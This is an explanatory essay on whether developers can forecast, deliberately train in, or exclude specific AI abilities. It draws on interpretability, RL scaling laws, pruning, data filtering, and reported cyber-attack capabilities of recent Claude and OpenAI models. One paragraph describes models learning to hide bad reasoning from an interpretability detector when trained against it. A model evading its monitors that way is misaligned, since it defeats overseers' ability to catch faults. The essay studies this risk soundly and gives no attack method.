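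The formula predicts a circuit, but it is less clear which abilities come with it. Accuracy at completing repeated pairs rose slightly later than the induction heads formed, partly because accuracy counts only cases where the right token is the most probable one. Few-shot learning may not come with the circuit, since Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which it depends on a different set of heads. A developer who saw induction heads form might therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had become capable of few-shot learning.

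### Has anyone forecast an ability this way?

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still described predicting new abilities from internal structure as an area for future research. One obstacle it mentions is that most methods explain how a model produces a single token, while many abilities, such as writing a software patch, take a long series of steps.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a September 2026 preprint, claims to have predicted when a network would acquire an ability by studying its inside. It criticises earlier work for finding warning signs without testing them as forecasts, which would require predicting when an ability will arrive, with a margin of error, and counting the false alarms. Its method makes a separate forecast for each training run. Of the signals it compares, only one, based on a forerunner of the circuit behind the ability, gave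 early warning. To test for false alarms, the researchers removed the necessary data or changed the architecture in 18 runs so that the networks could not acquire the ability. The method raised no alarm in any of these runs.

This is the right kind of test, and it answers the complaint that circuits explain abilities only after the fact. But eighteen runs is a small sample. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of passing. A laboratory also cannot afford 18 failed training runs of a frontier model just to test the method, so anyone using it at that scale would have to trust that a false-alarm rate measured on cheaper models still applied.

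*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, accepts the principle that monitoring can give early warning when a mechanism forms before the ability appears. Some of its fine-tuning evidence is about behaviour instead of ability. For example, patterns inside a model can predict whether fine-tuning will make it misbehave in situations very different from the fine-tuning examples. There is still no well-documented case in which researchers used a circuit to predict a new ability in a frontier model before tests revealed it.

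Apart from scale, a further difficulty is that researchers can recognise the forerunner of a circuit only if they have already seen the circuit in a model that has the ability. For an ability that no model has yet, they have nothing to study. The best reply is that small and large models may work in similar ways. Induction heads form in nearly every transformer with at least two layers, and Olsson and colleagues argue that the mechanism is probably the same at every size, because so much of what they measured changes smoothly with size. If other circuits are as universal, researchers could learn to recognise them in small models. But induction heads do something very simple and appear in the first 1 or 2% of a large model's training. Nanda and colleagues, whose explanation is about as complete as any, warn that it took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small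 networks on one task.

### Building an ability in from the inside

Researchers can write a network's weights directly instead of training it. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so whoever writes the program knows what every part of the network does. Compiled networks do small jobs such as sorting a list, and researchers use them mainly to check whether interpretability tools can recover the known program. Tracr cannot produce abilities that nobody knows how to program, which are the reason developers train networks.

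In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers while keeping almost all of the weights at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They could then trace compact circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Training still determines which circuits form, so the method makes them easier to read but does not let a developer choose them. These sparse networks also need far more compute than ordinary ones to reach the same performance.

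The most ambitious proposal would intervene in training and leave the network as it is. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares current training to a lottery ticket because developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to see what each training example would teach the model and decide how much of that to keep.

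Goodfire gives the example of a text in which somebody solves a mathematics problem while talking like a pirate. Training a model on many such texts makes it better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire takes the gradient, the set of weight changes that the text would cause, and splits it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label. Some features concern arithmetic, some concern pirate speech, and others are accidents of the text, such as a habit of starting sentences with "So". The developer would then keep the changes for arithmetic and discard the rest.

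Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to learn it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but doesn't describe them in the essay. It acknowledges that a developer could more simply write training examples without pirates. It says its techniques can currently shape only fairly simple behaviours and rewire only small circuits. The long-term goal is for training to reliably produce any complex computation a developer specifies.

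Even if it worked perfectly, this kind of selection could only choose from what the data offer, so it would be more useful for keeping out unwanted lessons than for creating an ability the examples don't teach. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, after pretraining has formed most of the model's internal structure.

The tools give only a partial picture, so a developer would be editing something only half understood. Goodfire agrees that the tools are incomplete but says that progress does not require a full explanation, because broad traits such as caution or wordiness are already fairly easy to detect and shape. That answer is reasonable for traits, but a specification for a patching model concerns an ability with many steps, and Goodfire says that the field is only beginning to understand circuits.

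Critics also worry that training against an interpretability tool will ruin the tool. If a detector flags bad reasoning and training penalises whatever it flags, the model may learn to do the same reasoning where the detector misses it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the LessWrong forum, raises this objection but notes that choosing among parts of a gradient seems different from penalising a model for setting off a detector. The post leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid the problem.

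Goodfire replies with one experiment. It used a detector of false statements to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, but ran the detector on a copy of the model that training could not change. Goodfire reports that false statements became less common and that the detector still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens. This is a company's account of its own method, and it concerns a tendency to make things up, not a new ability. Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools during training and another to check the result. It admits that this is untested, and that the check would be less independent than it looks if both sets rest on the same assumptions about how networks store information.

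## Can developers train in an ability they have chosen?

Developers who want a particular ability mainly use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This raised the invented patching model from 38% to 92%, but results from real experiments are less clear-cut.

### From a task class to a trained model

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They began with supervised fine-tuning, then followed a five-step procedure.

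1. Choose a task class. They chose mathematics problems with a definite final answer.
2. Build the problems and an automatic check. They took a set of about 53,000 problems with known answers. A program discards the model's reasoning and compares its final answer with the correct one.
3. Sample attempts. At each training step, the model attempts 48 problems 16 times each.
4. Reinforce the successes. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns −1.
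5. Test on held-out problems. Every 100 steps, the model attempts 1,000 problems that play no part in training.

In the fourth step, the training program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each incorrect one has −0.5. The program then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the incorrect attempts less probable. It doesn't identify which step solved the problem, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a correct attempt as much as the key idea. But over thousands of problems, useful steps appear in correct attempts more often than detours do.

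If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is nearly 100% when $p$ is 50%, 15% when $p$ is 1%, and 0.16% when $p$ is 0.01%. Khatri and colleagues also permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the score the model eventually reached.

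Developers can reuse training problems, which makes a limited supply less of a constraint. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeated smaller sets of problems more times while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Repeating a set 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, meaning it did worse on new problems. If that holds for software, 20,000 old flaws, each used 25 times, could stand in for 500,000 training problems.

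### Which tasks can developers train this way?

Wei claimed in 2025 that the easier a task's answers are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He named five properties that make a task easy to verify. The table applies them to two of his examples, the task of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size and the task of inventing a healthy diet.

| Property | Packing hexagons | Inventing a diet |
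|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly, since people may value weight loss, long life and a healthy heart differently |
| Checking an answer takes seconds | Yes | No, a trial takes years |
| A checker can handle many answers at once | Yes | No, each diet needs its own volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | No, volunteers differ and don't always keep to the diet |
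| A checker can rank the answers | Yes, by size | Only after the trials end |

Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes many solutions and builds on the best, on packing problems. Nobody could train a model by running a real diet trial to check each attempt, because training can take millions of attempts. The longest training run by Khatri and colleagues took about 7,400 steps with at least 2,048 attempts in each, or more than 15 million attempts in total.

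But packing hexagons is a poor test of whether developers can train in an *ability*. As Wei points out, AlphaEvolve needs to solve only the problem it is given, so it doesn't matter whether the solution helps with any other problem. By contrast, a developer who promises a model that can patch flaws has to show that it can repair flaws it has never seen.

Wei's broader evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, most of which are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so their record can't show how much verifiability matters.

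The five properties also describe the task rather than the model. Anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number with a single multiplication, but a model that never finds them gets no reward. Wei limits his prediction to tasks that are possible to solve, so this example doesn't contradict it, but a developer usually doesn't know beforehand whether a particular model can solve a task.

More practically, he points out that developers can make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check it in advance, such as an answer key for mathematics or a thorough set of tests for code. The patching team did this by collecting a known attack for each of the 20,000 flaws, although a patch might stop that attack without stopping others.

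### A curve for the gains

Khatri and colleagues found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of training, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors that run neural networks. The other symbols have these meanings:

- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds.
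- $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose $R_0$ is 0.3, $A$ is 0.6, $B$ is 1 and $C_{mid}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours. At 10,000 GPU-hours the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.45, and at 100,000 it is 0.3 + 0.3/1.1, or about 0.57. Another tenfold increase adds only about 2 percentage points. If the customer asked for 90%, more training with this model and method would not be enough, because the pass rate cannot exceed $A$, which is 60%.

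The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and forecast a ceiling of 0.645. The completed run levelled off at about 0.65. In three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by no more than 0.015, so the team adopted an error margin of 0.02.

The forecast was accurate, but it was easy to make because the model had little left to gain. According to the fitted constants ($C_{mid}$ of 10,909 and $B$ of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The forecast was still useful, because a power law fitted to the same half of the run put the ceiling at 100%.

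The ceiling also depends on the developer's choices. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. A developer who compared the two limits in short runs would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71.

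Some training methods fail before performance levels off. When Khatri and colleagues trained with a recipe based on DeepSeek's, the run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. They traced such failures to attempts that reached the length limit before giving an answer. Once 10 to 15% of attempts ended this way, performance usually fell and did not recover on its own.

The curve describes one model trained on one set of problems with one method, and the developer can fit it only after starting the run. It is useful for deciding whether to continue, but to specify an ability in advance, the developer would need the forecast before paying for the run.

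### Curves that agree and then part

Other teams have fitted different formulas to the same kind of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The table shows how the two can diverge, using the S-shaped curve from the example above and a version of the simpler law that matches its height and slope at 10,000 GPU-hours.

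| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line in the logarithm of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40.0% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.7% | 79.5% |

No realistic test could distinguish the straight line from the S-shaped curve between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. But a developer who needed 60% would expect to reach it at about 74,000 GPU-hours if progress followed the straight line, and would never expect to reach it if progress followed the S-shaped curve.

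Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in real training. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws, the straight line and the S-shaped curve, to the first 200 steps of each run, and both matched the data almost perfectly. They then continued each run to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but in the mixed run the average score and several individual tests levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A developer who chose a law based on either run would have chosen the wrong one for the other.

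The forecasts worked well for mathematics tests and less well for coding and planning. Scores on individual benchmarks also deviated more from the curves than the average score did, which matters to a developer who has promised a particular ability.

Tan and colleagues used a third formula:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N)$$

$L$ is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and $k(N)$ and $E(N)$ are constants for a model with $N$ parameters. Unlike the S-shaped curve, this formula has no accuracy ceiling below 100%, but it also fitted its data very closely. Its advantage is that developers can use it across model sizes. Tan and colleagues used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict $k$, the rate of improvement, for a 72-billion-parameter model, and the prediction was close. This is nearer to what a specification needs, because the prediction used no data from the large model's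 training run. However, a developer also needs to know how well the large model performs at the start of the run, which depends on its pretraining.

### What pretraining has to supply

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because testing many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on ordinary language models would cost too much. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train some of the models on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

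The pretraining loss strongly predicted the score after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues compared models given the same amount of reinforcement learning and found a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 between the models' ranking by loss and their ranking by score. The correlation rose as reinforcement learning continued. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster.

With little compute, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning on puzzles could not make up for weak pretraining. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

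Loss was a much poorer guide when Patel, Reddy and colleagues used it to rank 18 models from six families. It worked better for the chess models because they all learned from the same kind of games and the puzzles tested the same subject. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained mostly on mathematical text. This is encouraging, but it is one small model in one subject. For a general model pretrained on many subjects, overall loss may be a much poorer guide to patching.

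A developer may also want to know whether a planned model will succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) forecast scores on tests where small models score close to zero. They gave the models varying amounts of help, such as the first part of a worked solution, and fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together. Setting the help to zero on this curve gives a forecast for the original test. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, they forecast the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The true score was 25.9%. The best version of their method came within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary curve missed by 13. They did not train that model with reinforcement learning, but a pass rate of 26% would give it plenty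 of successes to learn from.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has. They usually study this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves on the first attempt, and Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$.

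Training can raise Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while lowering Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and reduces the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, Pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, while Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

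Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models did better on the first attempt, but that their base models matched or overtook them when given enough attempts. On this view, training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Other teams reached the opposite conclusion the same year. Liu and colleagues reported that longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve, and Yuan and colleagues argued that training combines existing skills into new ones.

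Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. The most common result was a higher Pass@1 and a lower Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, Pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether the team trained on mathematics alone or added code.

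They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, using 16 answers per question from each version. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers took an approach not found among the base model's 16. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16.

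A model may be able to use an approach that appears in none of its 16 answers. If the base model took an approach 5% of the time, all 16 answers would lack it in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of reasoning, that training can raise or lower Pass@N just by changing how often a model uses the approaches it already has. A higher Pass@1024 therefore doesn't show that the model has gained a new approach.

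Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can estimate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. These results help explain why the score on a single attempt (Pass@1) improved much more than the score over many attempts.

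None of this shows that training can create an ability from nothing, and it is hard to see how it could, since the model must succeed at least once before training can reinforce the success. Whether training creates an ability or strengthens an existing one hardly matters to a customer who needs a model to repair flaws. Raising the success rate from one in a hundred attempts to nine in ten turns a model that is useless for the job into one that can do it.

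The distinction matters more to the developer, who could let the base model attempt each practice flaw 1,024 times before paying for months of training. Flaws that the base model never repairs are poor candidates for training, but it may still work on some of them. On BoxNet, the trained model solved 51% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts, so it must have solved some that the base model missed in as many tries.

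### How far do the gains carry over?

Testing a model on held-out problems from the same collection shows whether it has learned more than the answers to its practice problems, but not whether it has improved at anything else. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on other tasks. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
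|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at mathematics. Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma, a Google model, did the reverse. Gemma had already been through post-training and Qwen had not, which may explain part of the difference. The developer could not have predicted these side effects from the training problems, which were the same for both models.

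Some apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after training on mathematics. Since Qwen had not been through post-training, much of that rise could come from learning to answer the question and then stop.

Tan and colleagues found that gains in mathematics carried over to other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions, but barely to programming or science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Khatri and colleagues found that even within mathematics, with small batches, the score on held-out problems kept rising after the score on separate benchmarks had stalled.

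Amodei's answer to this problem was to train on many kinds of task at once. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a very small scale by adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose to 46.2%, compared with 33.1% after mathematics alone, and it also improved at programming. But its scores for using tools and following instructions fell slightly further. A large developer would train on far more than two subjects, so this result doesn't settle whether Amodei is right.

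Imitating a stronger model can improve the chosen ability more than reinforcement learning does, but with larger losses in other abilities. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Qwen model on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. It scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, nearly twice the result of reinforcement learning on mathematics, but its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8% and its instruction-following score from 66.2% to 22.0%. This method also requires a teacher model that already has the ability, and a developer at the frontier may not have one.

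The patching model needs less transfer than this, because the customer's flaws are the same general kind as the practice flaws. But if the 500 test flaws come from the same programs as the 20,000 practice flaws, a 92% pass rate may partly reflect familiarity with those programs. The developer should keep some entire programs out of training, including some as large as the customer's, and measure the pass rate on flaws in those programs.

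## Can developers get one ability without getting others?

The invented patching model repaired 92% of the flaws, but it could also exploit 55% of them, although its specification ruled that out. The simplest way to avoid the unwanted ability would be to train a model only on the task it is meant to do. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues studied when that can work. They note that the best models for mathematics and code can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, which a coding assistant doesn't need to do.

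### When a skill depends on simpler ones

The experiment builds on Michaud's earlier parity puzzles. Each of the four simple puzzles has its own four positions among 64 digits. A composite puzzle switches on all four at once, and the answer is whether the 16 positions contain an odd or even number of 1s.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five puzzles. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them had learned the composite puzzle, typically within the first 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite puzzle alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

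The composite puzzle is hard because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and finding most of the right positions doesn't help. There are only 635,376 ways to choose the four positions in a simple puzzle. A network that has learned the simple puzzles can combine their answers, so it then has to learn a puzzle with four inputs instead of 16. For example, if three of the four groups contain an odd number of 1s and the other contains an even number, the total is odd.

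Networks with two hidden layers can combine answers in the second layer. They learned much faster than networks with one hidden layer and succeeded more often (27 out of 40, compared with 19). But even networks with one hidden layer learned faster with the simple puzzles than without them, so combining answers can't be the whole explanation.

Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They note that developers of self-driving cars don't need to train them on a broad collection of text. Patching probably has some of the task's structure, since a model must be able to read C before it can repair it. Developers don't need to exclude the ability to read C, but they have difficulty when an ability they do want to exclude shares a step with the one they want, as attacking a flaw does with repairing it.

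### Cutting a skill out afterwards

A developer could instead train a model broadly and then delete the unwanted skills. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether skills are separated this way, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity puzzles, then tried to keep the composite skill from one family and remove the one from the other. They pruned the networks by measuring how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted puzzle, then deleting the neurons that changed it least.

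In many networks the two skills shared neurons, so the researchers couldn't remove all of the unwanted skill without damaging the wanted one too much. In other networks the skills separated cleanly. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, because nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to keep its skills separate. One hypothesis for the sharing is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

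The researchers got a cleaner separation by training the network further on the wanted puzzle with a penalty on its weights:

$$\text{loss on the wanted puzzle} + \lambda \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each $g$ is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, the $\theta_i$ are those weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root gives the combined size of a neuron's weights. Before scaling by $\lambda$, two neurons of size 1 add 2 to the penalty, while a single neuron with the same total of squared weights has size 1.41 and adds only 1.41. Training therefore concentrates the wanted skill in a few neurons and pushes the rest towards zero. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they could not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

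Their results for language models were less clear. They pruned Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to specialise in Python code, then trained it a little more. For a model of a given size, this took less data than training from scratch or training a small model to imitate a larger one. But after the extra training, deleting parts of the network at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The researchers therefore did not find a separate set of "Python neurons" with this method, if Llama has one. They also did not test whether the pruned models had lost their other abilities, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning makes a model good only at Python.

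### Leaving a subject out of the training data

It may be easier to stop a model from learning something than to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that know ordinary biology but lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a public set of questions about related but harmless facts as a stand-in for that knowledge.

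They filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary and passed any document with fewer than two. This cleared more than 90% of the text with little computation. A small neural network could then check the remaining documents and restore the harmless ones. For one model, the researchers skipped this second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. For another, they used the second stage only in the last part of training, where it roughly halved the number of documents discarded and used less than 1% of the training compute. All the models, including an unfiltered one for comparison, had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

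Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models scored at chance on this version and showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although some methods applied after training lowered those scores further.

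The models trained on filtered data still lacked most of the excluded knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. Knowledge that developers remove after training has often been recoverable, and O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as existing alternatives.

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but the model can still understand the missing material when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. This ability would violate a specification that, like the patching model's, lets testers supply any tools they can devise. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this ability, since a company that keeps its model's weights private could give trusted users access to a specialist library and withhold it from everyone else.

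They also tried to strengthen the effect by teaching the models false biology. This gave no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them exploit patterns in the test questions.

### Filtering by the word

A document about gardening may contain one sentence about a disease, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole document. Models can learn from such stray text. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. The models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as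 the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology.

A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model could not read them either. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way, then calculated how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as badly as these models.

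For the largest model, the answer was about 7,000 times less compute for token filtering with the placeholder and about 30 times less for document filtering. If the exponent from Hoffmann's scaling law also held for medical text, the avoidable loss would be nearly four times as large with token filtering as with no filtering, and 1.7 times as large with document filtering. The figure of 7,000 is partly an extrapolation, because the models in the study covered much less than a 7,000-fold range of compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers who want to use them on far larger models.

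The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. Performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions. Despite lacking medical knowledge, the placeholder model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused others. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. With token filtering, a developer could leave out an ability and still control how the model responds when someone asks for it.

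The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge, such as medicine and biology, than on narrower behaviours. These domains are large bodies of facts, and a reader can usually tell which sentences belong to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists attacking and defending computer systems as a case where harmful and useful skills may be too intertwined for filtering to separate. It also treats as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from the harmless data left after filtering.

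The patching developer is in this situation. The developer could remove every published attack from the training text, but an explanation of why a flaw is dangerous teaches a model something about both repairing and exploiting it. If an attack mostly combines ordinary programming and debugging, the model could still learn the skills it requires. The developer could train pairs of models, with and without this material, and compare how well each repairs and attacks. But the models would have to be large enough to repair or attack, which makes the experiment expensive.

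### Attack skills as a by-product

The closest real counterpart to the patching model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit flaws as it does. They attribute this ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model much better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

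A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The table compares the two models on Anthropic's own tests. The last two rows come from a test on about a thousand open-source projects, in which Anthropic graded the crashes each model could cause on a scale from level 1 to level 5.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
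|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at the two mildest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete control of the program (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

The number of mild crashes roughly doubled, while cases of complete control rose from zero to ten. Results from the model after Opus 4.6 showed that the gap between repairing flaws and attacking them had been a stage in the models' development, not a result of anything about patching. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, a rate below 1%, so a customer who had tested it might have concluded that a model can repair flaws without being able to attack them.

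The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview separately and also found it a step up from earlier models, at a time when models were already improving rapidly. The evidence for what caused the improvement is weaker because it rests on Anthropic's account of its own training. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out training on many debugging and security tasks without making attacks the goal.

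Anthropic has since tried to limit these abilities. While training Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", the company said in a quote published by ITPro. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the model more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but similar in cyber abilities. This is consistent with the effort having worked, but nobody outside the company can tell how much difference it made without a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

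Anthropic withheld cybersecurity-focused training from Opus 5, released in July 2026, but according to Quartz (2026), the model still improved in that field. On tests with open-source software, it found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But it turned flaws into working attacks in only 4 challenges, versus 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to the best of the company's general-purpose models in overall intelligence but behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity.

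This is the best sign so far that a developer can partly separate the two abilities, since defenders mainly need to find flaws and Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at that. But the two models may differ in size and in much of their other training, so the training that Anthropic withheld may not explain the gap in attacks. Opus 5 also succeeded in four challenges, so it still has some ability to attack.

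OpenAI's case is less clear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is at this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

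On 1 September, OpenAI assigned the model that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

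OpenAI does not say in either announcement whether it trained Astra for these abilities, so the case is not evidence that they arose without targeted training. There is some reason to suspect that it did train for them, because SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to identify software flaws. Even so, Fortune (2026) noted that the same skills that made that model good at writing and testing code also raised security concerns.

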